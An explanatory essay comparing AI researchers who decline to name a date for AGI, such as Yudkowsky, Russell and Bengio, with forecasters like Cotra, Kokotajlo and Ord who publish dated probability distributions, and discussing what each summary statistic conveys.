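# Refusing to name a date for AGI versus publishing timeline probabilities

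## What does it mean to publish a timeline, and what counts as declining to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Many of the people who build or study AI expect it to arrive, and a "timeline" is a person's view of when. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that before ChatGPT, a forecast of ten to twenty years counted as a short timeline. Today "short" means two to five years, and many of the people known for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty.

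Some people with views on when AGI will arrive publish dated probabilities and revise them publicly, while others say they will not name a date. The best known of those who refuse is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades and thinks that naming specific years harms one's own thinking. Most of the field falls somewhere between, and it is often hard to tell what someone has committed to with a passing remark such as "I have a two-year timeline."

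### Which event the date refers to

A date for AGI has to refer to a specific event, and researchers have never agreed on what that event is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to the paper, the two sides of the resulting dispute largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

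The choice of event can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two results from a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

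Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their bar is lower than the survey's 2047 milestone, which requires a machine to do every cognitive task. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their argument, no individual person can do that, so it would be unrealistic to require it of a machine. Two people can therefore name years decades apart and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

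Forecasters who publish numbers usually give their own definition of what they are forecasting. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts several milestones separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of them. "Automated Coder" is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which the group treats as AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave a separate date for each,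 with even odds of the first by early 2032 and of the second by January 2035.

Ord thinks "AGI" is a useful term even though it is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from below and prepare for, even though none of them could say at which step they entered it. He thinks the concept works well at a distance but badly close up, and that we are already reaching the edge of the cloud. A shared definition would not end the argument about timing, since Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

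### One distribution and three summaries of it

Someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive can give a probability distribution, which assigns some probability to each of the coming years and the rest to the distant future and to never. Forecasters draw it either as a hump, which shows how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, or as a rising line, which shows the chance that it will have arrived by each year.

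Forecasters commonly summarize the probability curve with three statistics. The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely.

Ord's March 2026 essay uses Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as its main example. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

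These numbers are so far apart because the probability curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than the present, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. Kokotajlo put 40 percentage points in the roughly three years between the start of his interval and his median, and spread the next 40 over more than two decades.

Kokotajlo's view could be summarized as "2028", "2030" or "no idea", and each answer is defensible. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but thought the milestone was almost three times as likely to come later. He gave even odds of it arriving by 2030. Ord complains that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean something like three to five, and so miss both the 10% chance of arrival within a year and the 10% chance of a wait beyond twenty-five. He imagines a policymaker who has the curve explained properly and concludes that the forecaster has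 no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord calls that a much better summary than "4 years", though he concedes that it understates how much information the curve contains.

"No idea" leaves out much of the information in Kokotajlo's distribution. If it meant an even spread over the rest of the century, the years 2026 to 2028 would get about 4%, whereas Kokotajlo gave them 27%. By Ord's reading, the distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. A government told only "no idea" would miss that nearly two thirds of the probability fell within two terms. Such estimates also change over time. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), with Kokotajlo among its co-authors, gave a 35–65% chance of the same milestone before 2028,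 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Confusing one statistic with another can distort reports of how a forecast has changed. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The year in the title was his mode, and his median was already 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. In articles on how the group's forecasts had since changed, several newspapers compared that old mode with the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median value, which is not always the median arrival date. One of them, the *Washington Post*, also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's newer median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* rejects both comparisons but concedes that the group had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

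In everyday talk, it can be unclear which statistic a timeline refers to. Koby Lewis (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, asks which number the "two" is. It can't be the mean, the average arrival date weighted by probability, for anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving, perhaps because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban, since that average would be infinite or undefined. Such a person could instead be giving the mean of only the cases in which AGI does arrive, the median, or some other percentile. Lewis guesses that most people intend the median. A commenter replied that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

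A person can truthfully report a single forecast as several different timelines. Suppose someone gives 40% to AGI arriving in two years, 30% to ten years, 20% to forty years and 10% to never. The mode is two years. The median is ten, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% there. The mean of the cases in which AGI arrives is (0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) ÷ 0.9, or about thirteen years.

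A median year can also leave out the chance that a milestone never occurs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of how likely one demanding milestone is to occur and in what year if it does. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2047. A forecaster who gave both answers would put the chance of the milestone occurring by 2047 at 40% (half of 80%), so their even-odds date would be later.

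Forecasters can also leave their conditions unstated. The AI Futures Project had published numbers for more than a year before Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts assumed no government intervention to slow AI down. Some of them had been assuming this and others had not. They settled on forecasts that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

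### From silence to a full curve

Saying nothing is one end of the range of public practice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, observes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013 and thought AGI within his lifetime plausible, but AI Futures Project can find no number from him before 2018.

The next kind of statement gives timing only in words, such as "it could be soon". The summary of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* opens with the claim that AGI "isn't super likely to come super soon". Such phrases feel informative when the speaker and the audience share a rough sense of what "soon" means. In a passage from *Superforecasting* that a commenter quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner warn that this shared sense fades, and that years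 later the two sides argue over whether the forecast meant this year or this decade.

A loose range at least gives outer dates. When a reader asked how to talk about timelines with people who do not think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

A single year may convey less than a range, though it sounds more definite. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out how likely the company thinks this is but cannot, because some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50% and others do not. Without a probability, readers can't tell whether a named year is a median, a mode or an early possibility worth preparing for.

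Giving probabilities for several dates removes most of that doubt. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For readers who find this too probabilistic, he adds a most likely scenario, with AGI in 2031. Because he labels both, readers can tell this mode from his median, which is three years later.

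The most complete way to publish a timeline is to give the whole probability curve, as Ord and Kokotajlo do. The AI Futures Project also publishes the model behind its forecasts, with settings that readers can change, and separates the model's raw output from its members' "all-things-considered" views, which adjust for what they think the model leaves out. In January 2026 Lifland's own median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than his model's, because he thought the model made the last stretch too slow. Few forecasters publish in this much detail or in the same format. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* uses guesses at researchers' 80% intervals to show them on one chart, because the researchers gave such different kinds of interval.

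### Four refusals

Declining here means saying publicly that one will not name a year or will not state probabilities, so someone who has simply said nothing has not declined. "She won't give a timeline" can describe four different refusals, and a person may make one without the others.

The mildest way to decline is to refuse to name a single year. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says the best single answer to the question of when is "We don't know". In the same interview he gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred. He objects to giving only a year, but he does give probabilities, so it would be a mistake to count him among people who decline to forecast.

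Refusing to state probabilities goes further. Someone who declines to put a probability on any date can still maintain that AGI will come sooner than most governments are planning for, or that one milestone will come before another. They can even name a year without giving a probability. Anthropic came close to this with its early 2027 date, though through loose wording and not as a stated policy. Yudkowsky has declined to give either a year or a probability.

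Refusing to discuss timing at all is rarer, or at least harder to document, because it leaves so little text behind. Sarma and colleagues don't go that far in their RAND report. They neither endorse a forecast nor give a number of their own, and they advise policymakers to replace the question "when will AGI arrive?" with one about how to prepare for a range of futures, but much of the report compares other people's dates.

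The last way to decline is to keep private an estimate one already has. The AI Futures Project reports that some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research sooner than the group does, and say so both publicly and in private discussions. Everyone else hears the private statements second-hand, without names or numbers. Surveys can publish individual forecasts without names, as Grace and colleagues did by plotting them as thin lines on a chart. Private estimates can also become public later. Lifland gave a median of 2038 in a workshop survey in January 2024, and two years later he listed it in the AI Futures Project's public history of its forecasts. Outsiders can't tell whether someone is keeping an estimate private or has never formed one, so the blank years in Kokotajlo's record, from 2013 to 2017, could be either.

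## Why have some researchers declined to name a date?

The fullest written case against naming a date is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which responds to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Using a method called "biological anchors", she estimated how much computation it would take to train an artificial neural network as capable as a human brain, then worked out when an AI project could afford that much. Her median was 2050. Yudkowsky's reply is an imagined conversation between himself, the foundation and several earlier forecasters. He argues that calculations of this kind cannot yield a date, and gives several reasons for not offering one of his own.

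### Two unknowns out of three

Yudkowsky declines to name a date mainly because it depends on three quantities, and forecasters can graph only one of them, the available computing power, which has risen steadily for decades. The other two are how fast researchers learn how to build minds and how much computing power an AGI would need at any given level of that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount required, which falls as researchers learn more. Yudkowsky is confident that this will happen, but nobody can say when, because nobody can graph how the requirement will fall.

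He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

His historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain's processing at about ten trillion operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 or so. The hardware arrived in 2008, but AGI did not come with it. Commenters under the dialogue disputed whether Moravec had promised that it would. One quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a machine with the necessary power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000, the price of a personal computer, by 2030. The commenter took him to mean that AI would transform the world somewhere between those dates, in which case his forecast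 has not failed yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, made the best reply to the main argument. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) says that Cotra's calculation helps to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If a brute-force way of training AGI would work, and some project could afford it by a certain year, then somebody will probably have built AGI by that year, either by brute force or by a cheaper method that nobody has thought of yet. Unknown future ideas can make the date earlier but not later, so ignorance of them does not make the calculation useless. Cotra had made this point in her report, but then adjusted towards later dates to allow for obstacles such as missing data, safety testing and regulation. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have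 pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The bound holds only if the brute-force method would work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design, trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Events have favoured Karnofsky, since large neural networks have gone far past GPT-3, and by July 2025 AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But these systems also used training methods that Yudkowsky's guess excluded, so nobody has tested exactly what he predicted.

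The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that computing power deserves more weight than Yudkowsky gave it. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, so it probably accounts for more of the progress. If so, computing power, the one trend that forecasters can extrapolate, is also the most important.

Another commenter tried to measure this with chess programs, starting from the one that won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have let an entrant win that event on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore appears far more important for reaching the 1995 level. Algorithms matter more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs hardly improve however much computing power they get. This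 gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, because computing power explains a lot about how quickly people reach a level that existing methods can reach, and much less about levels that need new ones.

Yudkowsky also suspected that the figure of 2050 came more from psychology than from calculation. He cited the writer Charles Platt, who had said that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and 2050 was exactly thirty years after Cotra's report. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit Platt's rule only loosely. His own median was forty years out, and he knew people who had read the same report and estimated fifteen or less. A line that a commenter fitted to past forecasts gave more than thirty years. With predictions later than 2100 excluded, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky added that if AGI arrives anywhere near when he or Yudkowsky expects, "a few decades"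 will have been a good answer for the past few decades.

### What a number does to people

Yudkowsky also calls naming particular years "cognitively harmful", arguing that a bad number pulls the thinking of both the forecaster and the audience towards it. He would rather discard Cotra's model entirely than keep it as one input among several.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali illustrates the harm by treating 2050 as the neutral starting point and insisting that anyone less than certain should move towards it. Yudkowsky answers that being unsure does not favour any particular date. Someone could claim to be so unsure that their median was 50,000 years away, but they would then have to be about 99% confident that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

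Refusing to give a number is a problem because most people already have one. Karnofsky wrote that the usual view outside the field is that AGI is nowhere close and can be ignored, and he valued Cotra's report mainly for moving people off that view. Without the 2050 estimate, they would have kept it. He agreed that the report gave people such as Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner on other grounds, no reason to change their minds.

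Yudkowsky gave a related reason, saying he had avoided turning his sense of the timing into probabilities for fear that the stated numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". Earlier in the same dialogue, though, he advised anyone who can't find a sharper model to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty and treat it as a record of their own ignorance. He also accepted that anyone who plans coherently is already weighing some futures more heavily than others, and that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050. So he has something like a distribution but declines to write it down. Psychologists have tested whether writing such judgements down as numbers makes them worse.

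He also says that AGI timelines are bad for mental health, and worries that other people have weaker defences than he does. He offers only his own experience as evidence. It is not clear that leaving out the year spares people much distress. In March 2023 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that young people should not expect a long life, which a listener could well find harder to bear than a median with decades of uncertainty around it. The argument is a better reason to avoid dwelling on the question than to avoid publishing an answer.

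Yudkowsky's last complaint was that a long, careful report with many alternative calculations leads readers to give the result more authority, even when every calculation shares the same flaw. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had posted Cotra's report on a web forum as a draft for comment, in several Google documents, and had never pushed people to treat it as authoritative. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* also notes that the foundation called the document informal. Karnofsky's answer defends the foundation's intentions, but Yudkowsky was worried about the effect on readers, which neither man measured.

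A long report can spell out its assumptions so that critics can test them, which they can't do with an intuition. Yudkowsky himself used this advantage when he tested one of Cotra's assumptions against history. She had assumed that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a fixed task every two to three years. He argued that this implied researchers could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with techniques from before 2017 and only about twice the computing power, which he found absurd.

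### "I don't know"

Yudkowsky once named dates himself. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for when an AI would improve itself past human level. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention, though he says 2005 was more a target than a forecast, because people were dying for lack of superintelligence and he wanted to build it sooner. He does not think the date was foolish, since for all he knew at the time AGI by 2005 might have been possible. He now says his mistake was to treat Moravec's estimate as relevant, and that the correct answer was "I don't know."

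He refuses to argue that others must fail at forecasting because he did. But he says his younger self gained something from the mistake, because stating a plain date made him "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", whereas forecasters with wide, dignified distributions can avoid ever being clearly wrong. This is a good argument for naming a date, though it comes from the best-known person who declines to. Someone who answers "I don't know" is even harder to prove wrong than those forecasters.

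Yudkowsky offers a rule for planning instead of a date. He says that two years before the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb, some people thought each was fifty years off. He concludes that anyone without rare inside knowledge of where research is heading should adopt a policy that works with at most two years' warning, and perhaps less. The rule rests on a few famous inventions. It also makes a claim about timing, though a more modest one than a date, because it concerns only how late the signs will appear. Whether a date would lead to better plans is a separate dispute.

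The rule follows from a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that AGI is close. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky explained that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm solves that problem because everyone who hears it knows the others have heard it too. He expected no equivalent for AGI, so people who wait for an agreed signal will wait too long. A possible reply is that people respond to alarms because they have practised, and that forecasters could agree in advance on which AI achievements should count as an alarm. Publishing dated milestones is a step towards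 such an agreement.

Yudkowsky leaves open that someone could time AGI, but says that anyone who can should also be able to make bold predictions about the years before it. In his view, a model good enough to give 2050, even as the median of a broad distribution, should also yield checkable predictions about next year. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue replies that someone who gives a wide distribution isn't claiming much skill at timing, and so doesn't owe such predictions. That seems partly right, since a life insurer can estimate when its customers will die without foreseeing anyone's next illness. But the insurer has records of many past deaths, and nobody has a record of past AGIs, so near-term predictions are one of the few ways to learn whether a forecaster's model is any good. The AI Futures Project has since made such predictions, forecasting milestones short of AGI.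 Yudkowsky also made one when he guessed that scaled-up language models would soon level off, and so far it looks wrong.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In 2025 Yudkowsky published a shorter version of the argument with his colleague Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They consider it an easy call that someone will build smarter-than-human AI if companies keep trying, but a hard call to say in what year, and they don't claim to know.

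Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he wrote in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, he could not add that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The authors agree that this would have been very valuable to know. They also describe a 1903 *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wright brothers flew, which estimated that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years to develop.

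In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a September 2025 podcast interview, Soares used evolution to explain why it is hard to name a date. Someone watching monkeys evolve would have seen animals that were clever in some ways and foolish in others, and could not have told when one lineage would become able to build a civilisation. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, yet humans can do far more. If machine intelligence has a similar threshold, nobody knows how close it is. Soares said that, for all he knew, AI could cross it that year or in ten years, but that it probably wouldn't take twenty.

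That last remark weakens the division between easy and hard predictions. "Probably not twenty years" is a rough probability attached to a date, and Soares called it easy to predict. Many statements fall between "eventually" and an exact day in difficulty, and a published distribution consists of such statements. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 does not claim to know the year. The Szilard example has a similar limit. It shows that a warning can be worth giving without a date, and that the first person to see a technology coming may be unable to time it, but by the summer of 1945 the people building the bomb could plan the day of the test. Yudkowsky allows that timing may get easier near the end, which leaves open how near the end a forecaster has to be.

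### What the Metaculus estimates show

The two authors' most striking evidence that AGI's timing is hard to predict comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2021 the combined estimate for the first general AI was 2049. A year later it was 2037, and a year after that 2033. They add that many groups of experts have also shortened their timelines, as documented by the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it did so.

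The criticism behind these numbers is serious because a sound forecast should not drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance, but is sure they will say 50% next year, already has reason to say 50% now. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his 2021 dialogue when he says that if he had expected an argument to change his mind, he would already have changed it.

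The Metaculus figures alone are weak evidence of such a fault. Three estimates give only two changes, and if each were equally likely to go in either direction, both would make the date earlier a quarter of the time. Both changes also followed real news. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that AI at the level of ChatGPT looked decades away in 2021 and then suddenly arrived, and a forecaster ought to revise an estimate a lot after a surprise that large.

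A sound forecast can also drift later simply because the event hasn't happened yet. If an event has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, its expected date moves a year later for every year it doesn't happen. The Metaculus estimate moved earlier instead, so the change must reflect either surprising news or an error in the original estimate.

The wider pattern is harder to dismiss because many groups of experts erred in the same direction. Although they saw the same news and probably read one another's work, this suggests a shared tendency to underestimate progress. That counts against the 2021 forecasts but does not make forecasting worthless, since estimates that are reliably too late can be corrected by making them earlier. Forecasts have also moved in both directions since then. Daniel Kokotajlo postponed his median date by two years between April 2025 and early 2026, and his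 group shortened its forecasts again later in 2026.

The drift in Metaculus's estimates is visible only because Metaculus published them and kept the old ones. Researchers who said nothing in 2021 may have been just as wrong, or more so, but they left no estimates to check. Comparing the two groups by their public records therefore makes forecasting look worse than it is.

### Stuart Russell and the newspapers

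Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave one reason for not naming a date in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He said the missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, so nobody could make a quantitative prediction about them. As an example, he cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that energy would never be extracted from atoms. About sixteen hours later, Leo Szilard, annoyed by the speech, worked out the nuclear chain reaction.

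The claim about datasets and machines is the weak point in Russell's argument. He told Ford that one of the missing breakthroughs was a system that could understand language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems. Language models have since come a long way towards that, and much of the progress came from bigger datasets and faster machines, which are trends a forecaster can follow. But Russell, one of the field's leading experts, did not foresee which route would succeed, and this supports his argument that such things are hard to foresee.

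The second reason is that the press can sensationalize an estimate, even one given in confidence. When asked at a World Economic Forum meeting when superintelligent AI might arrive, Russell estimated that it would be within his children's lifetime. He stressed that this was strictly off the record, as the meeting's rules required. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, quotes his account that in less than two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had an article citing his remarks, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

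In February 2024 Yudkowsky told a *Guardian* journalist that, if he were forced to give probabilities, the time remaining looked "more like five years than 50", and could be two or ten. HOLO reported the quotation under the headline *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024), which left out both the range and his reluctance to give probabilities.

These episodes are good evidence that journalists strip the hedges from spoken estimates, but weaker evidence that researchers should give no estimate at all. Both remarks were loose, made under pressure, and lacked a median or interval, and Russell did not intend his to be published. A written distribution with a stated definition is harder to misreport, though a careless journalist still could. Russell also did not withhold his estimate for long. When Ford pressed him, he said on the record that he sometimes says AGI will come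 in his children's lifetime, and admitted that this was a hedge, since life-extension technology might make that lifetime very long.

Russell has also described the timing without a date. In a *Daily Telegraph* interview that Gulf News reprinted, he said that at least half a dozen significant steps remained before superintelligent machines, and that they could come overnight. Yudkowsky has similarly guessed that zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are needed. Counting steps lets researchers share what they know about the problem without estimating how long each step will take, which is the part they know least about. Readers who want a number still have to look elsewhere, though in the same interview Russell mentioned that some serious researchers thought only five years were left.

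### How many decline when someone asks

Ford asked all 23 people he interviewed for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance that human-level AI existed. Five declined, despite what he calls his best persuasive efforts. Of the 18 who gave a year, 16 would do so only anonymously.

Ford reports that many of the researchers who were reluctant to name a year cited an unknown number of hurdles on the way to AGI. The spread of the answers supports their view, with years ranging from 2029 to 2200 and a mean of 2099. Four people named a year between 2029 and 2040, nobody named one between 2041 and 2067, and the other fourteen named 2068 or later. Ford also notes that many people, including some who refused to name a single year, were willing to give an interval.

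The two survey participants who went on the record were at opposite ends of the range, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil saying 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks saying 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's forecast "nonsense" and expected machines in 2029 to be only as smart as a mouse. Brooks was the most sceptical person in the survey and still named a date, so doubting that AGI is near does not require declining to name one.

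Some sceptics object to asking when AGI will arrive. Dihal, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that too many people are writing about superintelligence at the expense of present problems such as algorithmic injustice, and that only a few researchers should work on it. On this view, even a correct date would do harm by drawing attention to the wrong subject. But the objection depends on AGI being distant or unimportant, and sceptics who want to persuade others that it is distant will have to say roughly how distant.

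Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, refused Ford more flatly than anyone else quoted here. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, though he ruled out the next few years. He compared research to climbing a hill and finding more hills behind it, with no way to count them. He also told Ford that when he saw computers writing captions for pictures in 2014, it was something he would have said a year earlier could not happen so soon.

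Five years later, Bengio did publish a range. He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, and now put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. So he had held a rough range despite saying he had "no clue", and it had since moved at least as much as the Metaculus estimate. Outsiders could not have tracked that change as it happened because he had not published the earlier range.

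## Why have others published dated probabilities?

Forecasters who publish dated probabilities often ask readers to find their mistakes. Some also want to pinpoint where they disagree with one another, help other people plan, or leave a record that anyone can check.

### Cotra's draft

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers of the forum LessWrong for comments on a forecast she was preparing for Open Philanthropy. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. "Transformative" meant that the AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten takes this to require AI about as smart as humans. Cotra also released her Python code and a tool that showed readers one another's guesses for the inputs. She warned that her figures were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the key charts on Facebook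 or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view.

To turn the biological-anchors method into a probability curve, Cotra made six guesses at how many calculations it would take to train a human-level AI. The smallest, 10²⁴, is the number a brain doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second performs while a person grows up. The largest, 10⁴¹, is her estimate for the whole evolution of animals with neurons. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them. The weights add up to 90%, and according to the research group Epoch AI, she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. She then projected that better algorithms would halve the calculations needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. The largest budget for one training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years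 after that. A run of 10³³ calculations, near the middle of her range, would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020. By 2040, after about eight halvings from algorithms and eight from cheaper computing, it would cost roughly $150 billion, about what the largest project would then spend. The probability that human-level AI arrives by a given year is roughly the total weight on the requirements that somebody could afford by then.

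Because Cotra had published every step, readers could change the ones they doubted. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put more weight on the childhood and evolution guesses, cut the assumed maximum spending from 1% to 0.1% of national income, and used his own rates of progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so they partly cancelled out, and the forecast may be less robust than the 13-year shift suggests.

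Another reader objected that training data might run out before computing power did. Someone replied that Cotra's framework already allowed perhaps 5% for that kind of obstacle, and that anyone who preferred 25% could enter it in her spreadsheet. They still disagreed, but they now knew which number was in dispute. Cotra also kept a public folder of reviews, including a critical one by David Roodman, who objected mainly to her "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. A more enthusiastic commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared her framework to a climate model and most of its rivals to extending a line on a temperature chart.

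*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's December 2021 answer to Yudkowsky, was largely about the report's purpose. Karnofsky called the report a tool for informing a timeline and said that nobody should read a finished timeline off it. Cotra had written much the same about her model, which gives the probability that some project could afford the computing power for transformative AI, not quite the probability that such AI exists. She thought the result was too high for 2025, because of obstacles such as missing data, and too low for 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

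Karnofsky valued the report for moving people away from the view that AGI can be ignored, and he judged older forecasts the same way. He admired Moravec's 1988 estimate, which he read as 2010 to 2020. If AGI came in 2060, around Karnofsky's own median, Moravec would have missed by at least forty years but still been closer than the many people who thought the subject not worth considering. This is a reasonable test for a forecast meant to make people take a subject seriously, but a foundation choosing between research that produces results in five years and research that takes thirty needs a more accurate forecast.

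Still, a rough curve gives readers something to compare with their own view. Alexander could set Cotra's distribution beside his own and decide how far to move. Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date without stating a distribution, so Alexander could only ask whether to update towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and she has moved it earlier again since.

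### Three forecasts of the same event

Comparing published forecasts works best when the forecasters answer the same question. In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation that LessWrong's Oliver Habryka hosted in November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil all estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their median dates were roughly 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil.

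Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same method, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and when somebody will have it. Kokotajlo thought it needed less, by a few powers of ten. He expected developers to do most of the training on short tasks and add only a little on long ones, whereas Cotra had put more weight on long tasks, which take far more computing power to learn from. They also disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive relative to limits on chip supply. For a few years, companies could scale up AI by buying more of the chips already available, but after that they would have to wait for the chip industry to grow. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive after.

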